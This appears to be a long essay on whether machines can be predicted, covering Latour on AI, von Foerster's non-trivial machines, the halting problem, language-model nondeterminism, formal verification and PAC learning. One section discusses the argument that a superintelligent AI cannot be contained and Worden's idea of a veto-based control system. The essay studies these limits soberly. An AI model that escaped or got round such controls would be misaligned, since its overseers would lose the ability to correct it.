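Latour wrote little about AI. In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, Venturini (2023), a sociologist who had worked with Latour, found only one piece devoted to it among his writings. The piece is an e-mail exchange with the American novelist Richard Powers, *A dialog with Richard Powers in Honor of HAL* (Latour and Powers, 1997). HAL is the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They discussed Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

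Powers wondered whether he could pass the test honestly himself, or whether consciousness is a kind of cheating that makes lower-level machinery look better than it is. Latour was unimpressed and, in passages that Venturini quotes, proposed a Turing test for shovelling, with a labourer on one side and an earth-moving machine on the other. Anybody could tell them apart, he said, because the machine shifts tons of earth and the labourer shifts kilos. People build machines to be more powerful than themselves, and he couldn't see why they should conclude from this "that machines are escaping us, and dominating us".

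He also thought the test unrealistic because it isolates a person and a machine that both depend on many others. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Latour described the match as one between two forms of humanity, with Kasparov and hundreds of years of chess tradition on one side and the stored games of past players and the labour of hundreds of IBM programmers on the other.

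Venturini applies the same reasoning to chatbots and image generators. These systems need engineers, investors, the people who wrote the text and drew the pictures they learn from, and low-paid workers who label data. "Unsupervised" learning, in his view, only moves the human work elsewhere. After early systems trained on the web repeated its racism and hate speech, companies also hired people to rate the systems' answers. He therefore dismisses the "singularity", the hypothetical moment when AI breaks free of its makers, arguing that in the history of technology "nothing ever breaks free from anything". He worries that AI will serve online advertising, which rewards whatever holds people's attention.

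Like Samuel, who held that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, Venturini finds people everywhere behind the machine. But Samuel used this point to deny that the machine contributed anything, whereas Venturini holds that technology always leads to places nobody anticipated, because so many things interfere with one another along the way. He recommends that people value chatbots' inventions, which others call hallucinations, instead of expecting a machine to be a neutral substitute for a journalist or a teacher.

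Latour's case against detachment is good evidence that machines depend on people, but much weaker evidence that people control them. Wiener's bankrupt factory owner had paid for everything the factory needed, but it still ruined him because he learned too late what it was doing. The earth-moving machine in Latour's comparison is stronger than its driver, but the driver decides where to dig. An autonomous system chooses its own next action, and the comparison does not show whether people can foresee that choice.

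Latour did not think computers were inherently intermediaries. In a 2003 essay on the future of criticism, which Venturini also quotes, he took up a comparison from Turing's paper. Turing had said that a machine given an idea might respond briefly and then fall silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing then asked whether a machine could instead resemble an atomic pile above a critical size, in which one incoming neutron sets off a growing reaction. Latour hoped for ideas that multiply in this way, and he wanted computers to stop being "objects defined simply by their inputs and outputs".

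### Can a mediator be deterministic?

A deterministic machine can be a mediator under Latour's definition, which refers only to a machine's inputs and not to its internal state. The learning thermostat is fully deterministic, yet the temperature of the room is a poor guide to whether it will switch the boiler on. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster similarly divided deterministic machines into "trivial" ones, which always produce the same output for the same input, and "non-trivial" ones, whose output also depends on their past.

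The definition also doesn't specify who is making the prediction, so whether something is a mediator in this sense depends partly on who that is. The calculator with the broken bar baffles its owner, but a repairer who knows which bar has failed can predict that 391 will appear as 331.

Another difficulty is that Latour combines changing what passes through with being hard to predict, although each can occur without the other. The thermostat's compromise of 19 °C is a transformation, but anyone could have calculated it. A slow postal service, by contrast, may deliver a letter unaltered on a day that nobody could have predicted.

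The word "never" is also a problem. The chancellor at her window can predict with confidence that most cars will slow down at the bump, and an insurer can forecast the number of accidents in a year without foreseeing any one of them. These successes are consistent with Latour's definition if "a good predictor" means one that names the exact output on each occasion, but they show that it would be wrong to infer from the definition that we can't forecast what mediators will do.

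His remark about specificity suggests a better version of the claim, that knowing the particular mediator improves the forecast. The penalty from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* can measure this improvement. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two learning thermostats is installed in a cold room. A forecaster who knows only the room's temperature must estimate the probability that the thermostat will heat at four on Monday morning. The best estimate is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever thermostat was installed. A forecaster who also knows which one was installed has an error of 0. The difference of 0.25 measures how much that thermostat's own history matters.

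The thermostat that uses an electronic die to time its readings gives a different result. Nobody can predict the minute of its next reading, and if two such thermostats have equally fair dice, knowing which one is on the wall doesn't improve the forecast. This thermostat is a mediator by Latour's wording about inputs and outputs, but not by his wording about specificity, because the two thermostats are interchangeable.

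### A claim about causes or a rule for sociologists?

Latour often presented his theory as advice about research. *On the Difficulty of Being an ANT* (Latour, 2005) is an imaginary conversation between a professor and a student. The professor describes actor-network theory as a largely negative method, from which a researcher can't learn in advance what form a subject will take. On this reading, the word "mediator" is a warning to sociologists not to assume that a fabric or a machine merely passes on some social force until they have looked at what it does.

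Advice of this kind can be useful without being true or false. A calculator that always gives the right answer doesn't refute the advice, because the sociologist has looked and found an intermediary. But the advice gives no reason to expect that a particular machine will surprise its makers.

Latour says that mediators "transform, translate, distort, and modify" what they carry, and swapping two thermostats can test that sort of claim. In a footnote to *Reassembling the Social* he goes further and calls causes and effects "only a retrospective way of interpreting events". He argues that the sun was not the cause of the lily before the lily had evolved a way to use sunlight. If he is right, we sometimes learn only afterwards what the inputs were, so a forecaster can't begin by listing them. This may well apply to the tenant and her letter, where an old grievance against the landlord might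 turn out to have mattered most. It is less convincing for a calculator, whose makers decided what would count as an input when they chose the keys.

Latour's distinction supports the conclusion that autonomous machines are unpredictable only if one combines the claim about causes with evidence about a particular machine and a particular predictor. The definition alone does not provide that evidence.

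### The quarrel over treating people and things alike

Some sociologists of science objected to treating things as actors. Collins and Yearley (1992) named their attack, *Epistemological chicken*, after the game in which children compete to stay longest in front of an oncoming car. They thought their colleagues were competing in the same way to hold the most radical position. One of their targets was Callon's study of scientists who tried to farm scallops in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Callon described the scallops as actors whose cooperation the scientists had to win, along with that of the fishermen.

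Collins's own principle of equal treatment concerned beliefs. *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (Collins, 2014) illustrates it with two groups of Irish Christians. One believes that the bread and wine of the mass become the body and blood of Christ, and the other that they only represent them. A sociologist should explain both beliefs by upbringing, without assuming that either group perceives the truth. More generally, Collins advises sociologists of science to proceed as though the natural world had no effect on what people come to believe about it.

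Treating scallops as actors would break this rule, because somebody has to report what the scallops did, and the experts on that are the marine biologists whose beliefs the sociologist set out to explain. Collins and Yearley argued that this seemingly radical move therefore gave scientists back their authority to say how things really are.

Callon and Latour replied in the same book, Pickering (1992), *Science as Practice and Culture*. They said that their critics had only one scale, with nature at one end and society at the other, so any step away from society looked like a surrender to the scientists. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people come to divide the world into these two parts. They wanted a single vocabulary for people and things, so that a researcher would not decide beforehand which of them had made the difference. They did not think that scallops or automatic door-closers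 should be treated as people.

The objection is strong for machines when only their makers can say what happened. A sociologist who wants to know why a chatbot added a deadline to a letter may have to rely on the company that built it. But the sociologist needs no expertise in chatbots to see that it added one, or that another chatbot did not. Repeating the request and trying other chatbots therefore give an outsider some independence from the experts.

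The reply is less helpful to a forecaster, who needs to know how people and things differ. Unlike a speed bump, a driver can explain why she slowed down, respond to the threat of a fine, or hear a prediction about her driving and do the opposite out of spite. But this difference doesn't separate all people from all things, because a chatbot can also respond to a prediction about itself. Venturini stresses that Latour never considered human and non-human actors the same, and found machines interesting because they do things differently from us.

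### Enchanted determinism

Once people accept that a machine transforms what its makers put in, the makers have a possible excuse for what it does. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) examine how people talk about deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns in large collections of data. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called its success "still a kind of magic", and François Chollet, then at Google, who described the ways engineers adjust their algorithms as "folklore and magic spells".

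"Enchanted determinism" is their name for a way of talking that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and character. "Determinism" here refers to the power these classifications have over people when institutions impose them, for instance in health care or criminal justice, without giving those people a say. One case they study is the attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces.

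Campolo and Crawford are concerned with systems that succeed, at least by the standards their engineers chose, rather than with products whose failures marketing hides. A system's accuracy gives institutions a reason to use it, and the mystery about how it works distances its designers and their employers from ethical responsibility and legal liability.

The claim of accuracy undermines the excuse. Imagine a company that sells a program for screening job applicants and says that the program is right nine times out of ten, but that nobody can explain why it rejected a particular woman. To know how often the program is right, the company must have compared its verdicts with how people later performed. It could use the same records to check whether the program's mistakes fall mostly on women, or on people over fifty. The company may honestly be unable to explain one rejection and still be able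 to forecast how many good applicants the program will turn away, and which groups they will come from.

Campolo and Crawford criticise how people talk about deep learning, and their argument doesn't show that anyone fully understands it. A company could use Latour's vocabulary to make the same excuse, by calling its program a mediator and meaning that the program had taken over. But in his account of the gun, Latour concluded that everyone and everything involved in an action must share the responsibility for it. He did not say how large the maker's share should be.

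## Predicting a machine whose rules are fixed

Many machines, such as lifts, cipher machines and tax programs, don't learn and always follow the same rules, but people can still fail to predict what they do. An outsider who can only press the buttons and watch may not know the rules, the internal state or all of the inputs. Even someone who knows all three may be unable to work out what the machine will do in time.

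### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster's distinction between trivial machines and non-trivial ones, whose output depends on their past as well as their input, concerns what an outside observer can predict. *How Recursive Is Communication?* (von Foerster, 2003) describes a trivial machine that adds 2 to any number. It turns 5 into 7, and would still do so after a million years on a shelf. Another turns the letter A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. After trying each of the four letters once, an observer can predict every output.

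On a non-trivial machine, pressing A may give B the first time and D the second, because earlier inputs have changed its internal state. Turing's clicking wheel is a small example. The builder has the machine's table of rules and can work out what it will do. An observer has to find out the table and the current state at the same time, and every test may change the state.

Fischer (2014) points to a real machine of this type, the Enigma, which Germany used to encipher messages in the Second World War. Pressing one of its 26 keys lit one of 26 lamps. Each press also turned at least one of the wired rotors between the keys and the lamps, so the next press went through different wiring. The receiving operator had a machine of the same design and a code book with the settings, so he could start in the same state as the sender and undo every substitution. Anyone who had the machine and its settings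 could therefore predict its output easily, while anyone else would find it extremely hard.

The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the rotor wiring of the Enigma cipher machine in 1932, with the help of documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. Codebreakers could also predict that the machine would never encipher a letter as itself. If they guessed that a message contained a certain phrase, they could rule out every position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext.

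Fischer argues that non-trivial machines do not explain human spontaneity. One of von Foerster's examples was a schoolboy who answers "green" when a teacher asks what 2 times 3 is. A machine with four output letters may surprise an observer with the letter it produces, but it can't produce a fifth.

### Counting the possible machines

Von Foerster argued that an observer usually cannot work out the rules of a non-trivial machine because there are too many possibilities. A machine with 4 inputs, 4 outputs and a single state is a list of four outputs, one for each input, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such machines. If the machine has 4 states, its table needs 16 entries, one for each combination of state and input. Each entry specifies one of 4 outputs and one of 4 next states, which gives 16 choices. The number of tables is therefore 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Some of these tables describe machines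 that behave identically, because renaming the states changes the table but not the behaviour an observer sees. There are 24 ways to name four states, so the number of distinguishable machines is roughly 24 times smaller.

Von Foerster's own figure is far larger because he allowed as many as 256 states. He counted the ways to assign one of 4 outputs to each of the 1,024 combinations of input and state, which gives 2²⁰⁴⁸. He gave this as about 10⁶²⁰, though it is closer to 10⁶¹⁷. His formula leaves out the choice of the next state, so the full number of tables is even larger.

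Von Foerster illustrated the point with a story about his colleague W. Ross Ashby, who built a box with 4 inputs, 4 outputs and 4 states. Ashby gave it to graduate students and told them to find out by morning how it worked. They were still writing tables at six the next morning, and Ashby told them to forget it because there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. That figure doesn't match the number of tables for a box of this size, and von Foerster did not explain it. Stuart Umpleby recalled in *Anecdotes* (2013) an aluminium box with two switches and two lights. He wrote that Ashby himself had spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work it out.

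A machine can still be identified when there are many possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item from a million, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining items. Two lights can show four patterns, so a record of 32 presses can take 4³² forms, exactly the number of possible tables. In principle, a few dozen well-chosen presses might be enough to identify the box. The students needed a good method for choosing the presses and using the results.

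### Turing's sixteen-figure program

Turing's sixteen-figure program is a harder case. He described it in reply to the argument that people can't be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. Turing agreed that nobody could write down rules of conduct for every situation. Even a rule about traffic lights fails if a fault makes red and green appear together. But he distinguished such rules from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which may hold even if nobody has found them. We can find such laws only by observation, and we can never be sure that we have searched enough.

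The program used only 1,000 units of storage and replied within two seconds, yet Turing doubted that even a thousand years of observation would let anyone meet his challenge to predict its answer to an untried number.

At one reply every two seconds, an observer would collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, covering fewer than two in every million of the 10¹⁶ possible questions. To predict the other replies, the observer would have to find the rule. If a unit of storage was one binary digit, there were at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, or about 10³⁰¹. Nineteen sixteen-figure replies could contain enough information to single out one of them. But the observer would have no practical way to find it, since there are far too many programs to try one at a time. Modern ciphers are secure for a similar reason. An eavesdropper may have enough evidence to determine the key but not enough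 computing power to find it.

Turing's example also shows a weakness in von Foerster's classification. Turing limited his challenge to untried numbers, which suggests that the program always gave the same reply to the same number. If so, it was a trivial machine, a type that von Foerster called predictable. A push-button lamp that alternates between on and off is non-trivial, because its response depends on its state, yet it is easy to predict. Predictability depends more on how much an observer needs to see and calculate than on whether the machine has a state.

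In an earlier lecture, *Disorder/Order*, von Foerster (1984) argued that predictability depends on the observer. He challenged the mathematicians in the audience to find a rule for the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0. The digits look random, but their English names are in alphabetical order. Von Foerster concluded that people invent order rather than discover it. But the digits were in alphabetical order before anyone in the audience noticed, so the example supports a weaker claim, that the way an observer describes something affects whether she notices a pattern.

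### When an outsider can identify a machine

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and observing its responses. He showed that for any finite series of tests, some other machine would give the same responses but behave differently later. For example, someone who has heard a doorbell play the same tune 999 times can't tell whether it will play a different one on the thousandth press.

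Moore also showed that a finite experiment can identify a machine, apart from differences that would never show in its outputs, under two conditions. The experimenter must know beforehand that the machine has at most a certain number of states and that it can get from any state to any other. A doorbell with at most ten states can't count to a thousand, so the experimenter can rule out a change that depends on counting a thousand presses. The second condition is also necessary, because if a machine jams permanently after one wrong button, the experimenter can't observe the rest of its state table.

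Moore's experiment could be impossibly long. Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gave a method whose effort grows much more slowly with the number of states, but it requires more help. The experimenter can return the machine to its starting state and try any sequence of inputs. She can also propose a complete table to a teacher, who either confirms it or gives her a sequence on which it fails.

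The experimenter assumes that two histories leave the machine in the same state until she finds a continuation that produces different outputs after each. She then splits them into separate states. Once her table is consistent, she proposes it. Each counterexample reveals at least one state she had missed, so a machine with 50 states requires at most 50 proposals.

Real machines seldom come with such a teacher. Engineers usually run many test sequences instead, so they may miss behaviour that appears only after a rare sequence. They have still used this method to recover the state tables of bank cards and network software. It is impractical for a computer's entire memory, because the work grows with the number of states, and even slow growth is too much when there are 2¹⁶⁵,⁰⁰⁰ of them.

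An observer can sometimes predict a machine's output without knowing its rule. In von Foerster's example, the rule is to take the square root of a positive number, then the square root of the result, and so on. Starting from 16, this gives 4, 2, about 1.41, about 1.19, and eventually values very close to 1. Repeated fourth roots or tenth roots also lead to 1, so the observer cannot tell from the final value which rule produced it. But someone who has seen the numbers settle can predict that the next will also be close to 1. The prediction is less safe if the machine, like the doorbell, might contain a hidden counter.

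### Why one prompt can give different answers

A large language model also has fixed rules while people are using it, unless its maker is retraining it. Its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, stay the same from one reply to the next. Yet a person who types the same question twice often gets different answers.

One reason a chatbot may answer the same question differently is that the question is only part of the model's input. The chatbot normally sends the model the whole conversation so far, instructions from the company, and sometimes notes from earlier chats. "What should I do about the stock?" may produce advice about soup in one conversation and about shares in another.

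Another reason is the random element in a chatbot's choice of words. The model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

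In practice, even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the remaining differences to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

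The results vary because a server saves time by processing many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums and therefore how it rounds them. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because thousands of parallel processors finish at slightly different times, but the study found that repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results. Anyone who knew every request on the server could in principle predict the result, but an individual user doesn't know how busy the server is.

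To measure the effect, the researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at a temperature of 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". A different word early on could lead to different sentences later.

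The remedy was to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the change and 42 seconds with an improved version of it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same remedy to SGLang, another program for running language models. Engineers can therefore avoid this source of unpredictability by giving up some speed. Removing it makes the answers repeatable, so anyone with a copy of the model can use it to predict them, but it doesn't help people without a copy.

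### What the halting problem rules out

Someone who has a machine's program, state and inputs can work through the program step by step, but no general method can tell what every program will eventually do. Work that Turing published in 1936 led to a proof that no such method exists even for the question of whether a program will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem.

The proof starts from the assumption that someone has written a forecasting program, F, that always reports correctly whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input. A programmer could then use F to write another program, C. When C receives the text of a program, it runs F to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. C then goes into an endless loop if F reports that the program would stop, and stops if F reports that the program would run forever.

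Now suppose that C runs on its own text. If F reports that C will stop, C loops forever, and if F reports that C will loop forever, C stops. F is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what F was supposed to do.

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a checker could always detect whether a program prints a rude word on at least one input. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, a programmer could write a new program that silently runs P on x and then prints a rude word. The new program prints the word only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines.

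Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, applied this reasoning to the control of AI. They imagined a program that runs P on x and then harms people. A method that could always tell whether a program will cause harm could also tell whether P stops. They assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and concluded that no algorithm can be certain to contain one.

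The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the title. It shows that no checker can give the right verdict on every program. A checker could still answer "don't know" for some programs, and a cautious operator could refuse to run those. Engineers may also still be able to write a particular program so that they can prove it safe. The construction applies to programs in general, including software that draws pictures. It matters more for a machine that runs whatever code a user gives it, because no method can correctly predict what that machine will do with every piece of code, even if people know everything about how it works.

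The theorems also assume unlimited memory. Turing noted that most actual computers have only a finite store. If a deterministic machine with a finite store receives no new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A forecaster can find out which by running it for as many steps as it has states. This is quick for a machine with ten binary digits of memory, which has 1,024 states. The Manchester computer had about 2¹⁶⁵,⁰⁰⁰, and no computer could ever complete that many steps. Von Foerster called problems of this size "transcomputational". For real machines, then, a complete forecast may be impossible for lack of time rather than because of the halting proof.

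### Can one only run the machine?

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its result with much less work than running it. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white cells and calculates each new row from the one above. If a cell's left neighbour was white in the row above, the cell is black when it or its right neighbour was black in that row; if the left neighbour was black, the cell is black only when both of the others were white. The middle cells of the first eight rows are black, black, white, black, black, black, white and white. Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut to calculating the later ones.

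Rule 90 allows a simple shortcut. Under this rule, a cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the row above. Starting from one black cell, the pattern is symmetrical, so the two neighbours of the middle cell always match. The middle cell is white in every row after the first, and anyone can predict its colour in the millionth row without calculating the earlier ones. A process may look irreducible only because nobody has yet noticed an argument like this.

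Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, so that no shortcut gives an exact prediction, people can still predict a good deal about it. Black cells can spread by at most one place per step, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the middle must still be white. A faster computer can also predict the exact pattern by running the same rule and finishing first.

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a complete theory of a large neural network would be a catalogue of billions of weights, which could be used for prediction only by running the network on the particular input. He also holds that nobody can deduce any general property that is true across a set of inputs, because an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. He thinks this would be just as true for future engineers or a superintelligence.

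Worden compares a network to a multiplier that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. He rightly says that if the multiplier passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases. But a computer could check the whole table against ordinary multiplication. A table covering all pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 100 million entries, which a modern computer can check in seconds. People can therefore prove a simple statement about the table even though it has no simple theory of its own.

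A network has too many possible inputs to check one at a time, so a proof has to cover many at once. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It calculates

u = max(0, a + b − 1)

v = max(0, a − b)

y = u + v

where y is the output. Neither u nor v can exceed 1, so y can never exceed 2. This is a general property of infinitely many inputs, and proving it did not require running the network on any of them.

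Checking each case separately gives a tighter limit, showing that the output y never exceeds 1. If u and v are both above zero, then y = (a + b − 1) + (a − b) = 2a − 1, which is at most 1. If only u is above zero, y is a + b − 1, and if only v is, y is a − b. Neither can exceed 1. If both are zero, so is y. The weights also limit the effect of small changes, since changing a by 0.01 can change y by at most 0.02.

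Worden's claim is therefore false of neural networks in general, but more reasonable as a warning about large ones, for which simple bounds are often too loose to be useful. A small change in a language model's scores can also make it choose a different token, as in the eight answers that said "New York City". Worden recommends surrounding a network with a control system that can veto its outputs, and proving that the whole system is safe. This would also be a bounding prediction, and one could prove it without predicting what the network will do within the limits.

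### Proving what a machine will never do

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or machine satisfies a precise statement of what it should do. Many such proofs use an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the program can break. For example, a program that controls the lights at a crossroads might have the invariant that the two directions are never both green. This holds at the start because both are red, and no step can break it because the program turns one green only while the other is red. The proof covers any order in which cars might arrive, however long the program runs. It doesn't cover the kind of fault Turing described, where the program is correct but the wiring lights the wrong lamp.

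For neural networks, the main difficulty is the number of cases. The tiny network above has two units, each either zero or active, which gives four cases. A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks of that size from an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network will advise a strong turn to the right. Their method splits a unit into cases only when it has to, so it usually avoids most of the combinations. Some proofs still took hours, and some attempts ran out of time. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

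Later methods are much faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, calculated bounds on graphics processors and reported speeds up to a thousand times those of some earlier methods. Large language models are still hard to verify because they are vastly bigger than the aircraft networks and because a proof requires an exact statement of the property. The aircraft property is easy to write as a formula about distances and angles, but nobody has an agreed formula for "never gives harmful advice".

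Ordinary software has been easier to verify, though the work used to take a great deal of labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, from 2005, as one of the first major successes. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into processor instructions, and its developers proved that it translates correctly. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

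In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned the existing tests into precise statements and proved them. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them, so nobody had to trust Claude or read the proofs line by line.

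The proofs concern 239 test programs that call the libraries. They show that each program will exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work also uncovered bugs that testing had missed for years. One, in a program that decodes images, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software"). In some cases Claude fixed a bug and then proved the corrected program safe.

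These proofs do not conflict with the theorems of Turing and Rice, because each proof is about a particular program. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If a real computer differs from the model, the guarantee may fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar case, in which fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover.

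### A machine that does the opposite of the forecast

Nearly all of these forecasts are made on the assumption that the machine doesn't receive them. Suppose an engineer builds a lamp with a sensor that reads the forecast on a screen. If the screen shows "on", the lamp stays off, and if it shows "off", the lamp comes on. The lamp is deterministic and its rule fits in one sentence, but nobody can display a correct forecast on the screen. If we write 1 for on, 0 for off, and f for the forecast, the lamp's output is 1 − f. The forecast is correct only if f = 1 − f, which is true of neither 0 nor 1.

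A forecaster who keeps her prediction in a sealed envelope has no such difficulty. She can read the screen and write down the opposite of what it says. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2010) use a similar distinction to explain why determinism does not guarantee that everyone can predict everything. An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict all of it, but a predictor inside it is part of what it is trying to predict, and its forecast may affect the result.

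A statistical forecast can sometimes be right even when the machine can read it. Suppose the lamp reads a probability p from the screen and comes on with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 30 per cent is wrong, because the lamp then comes on 70 per cent of the time, but a forecast of 50 per cent is right, because the lamp then comes on half the time.

Michael Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that a forecast might fail even if it is kept secret. Someone who wants to avoid being predicted, and who knows everything the predictor knows, could repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. A suitably built machine could do the same. David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966) replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that this argument assumes both sides have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor and the machine each have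 to work out what the other will calculate, so the time each needs depends on how much work the other does. If the machine has to act before it has finished repeating the predictor's calculation, a faster predictor may still be right.

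## What changes when the machine learns

The designers of a learning system write a procedure for finding the rule that the system will follow, rather than writing the rule themselves. They also choose the data and an objective, which is a way of scoring candidate rules. Running the procedure on the data produces the rule.

### One program, two rules

For example, a program might sort avocados by softness, which a sensor measures on a scale from 0 to 10. It classes an avocado as ripe if its softness is at least t, the only number the program learns. A greengrocer supplies some avocados he has already labelled, and the program chooses t to make as few mistakes on them as possible. If several values of t do equally well, it picks the point halfway between the softest unripe avocado and the hardest ripe one.

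Two greengrocers buy the program. One sells avocados for slicing into salads and the other for mashing into guacamole, so they have different ideas of ripeness.

| Shop | Labelled unripe | Labelled ripe | Learned t | Answer for softness 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 9 | 5 | Ripe |
| Guacamole | 3, 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 7 | Unripe |

As with the learning thermostat, the program's author can't predict either answer without the shop's list.

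A large language model has billions of learned numbers instead of one. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that code and mathematics still specify it completely, so in principle theorists could analyse it exactly. In practice the functions are too deeply nested and the data too messy, so most advances come from trying things out rather than confirming a prediction. Nguyen lists some predictable regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance and that models retrained on new data forget what they learned before. He considers these much narrower than the laws of physics, because they usually hold only in closely related settings.

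### A guarantee before training

Designers can sometimes predict how well a machine will perform before training it. They can use the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, to work out how many examples the machine needs.

The simplest version starts from a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is always right. The learner receives examples with correct answers, drawn independently and at random from the situations it will later meet, and picks any rule in H that agrees with all of them. The designers choose two tolerances. Epsilon (ε) is the share of mistakes they can accept, and delta (δ) is the acceptable risk that an unlucky set of examples leads to a worse rule than that. The number of examples, m, is large enough if

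m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules in the set and ln is the natural logarithm.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

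A machine with 20 yes-or-no settings has 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. If both tolerances are 0.01, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.01, or about 1,850 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 70 examples, while halving the acceptable share of mistakes doubles the total.

This is a statistical prediction. The designers can be 99 per cent confident that the machine will be right at least 99 per cent of the time, but they don't know which cases it will get wrong. A household robot that learns which objects to throw away might make only harmless mistakes, such as keeping old newspapers, or its mistakes might all be passports thrown away. The guarantee covers only situations like those in the examples the robot learned from. If the household later has a baby and toys cover the floor, the guarantee no longer applies.

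Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, doubt that designers can often check the theorem's conditions. When a machine learns to recognise tigers from photographs, nobody can write down the correct rule, so nobody can confirm that H contains it or anything close. Some photographs may also be mislabelled. The formula also sets too high a requirement for large networks. It gives about 1.1 trillion examples for a network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 binary digits, yet such networks often do well with far fewer.

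Engineers usually hold back some examples during training instead, and test the finished machine on them. The test involves only one candidate rule, so |H| is 1 and the formula gives 461 examples. A network of any size with a true error rate above 1 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 461 fresh random examples all right. The remaining errors may still include the passports.

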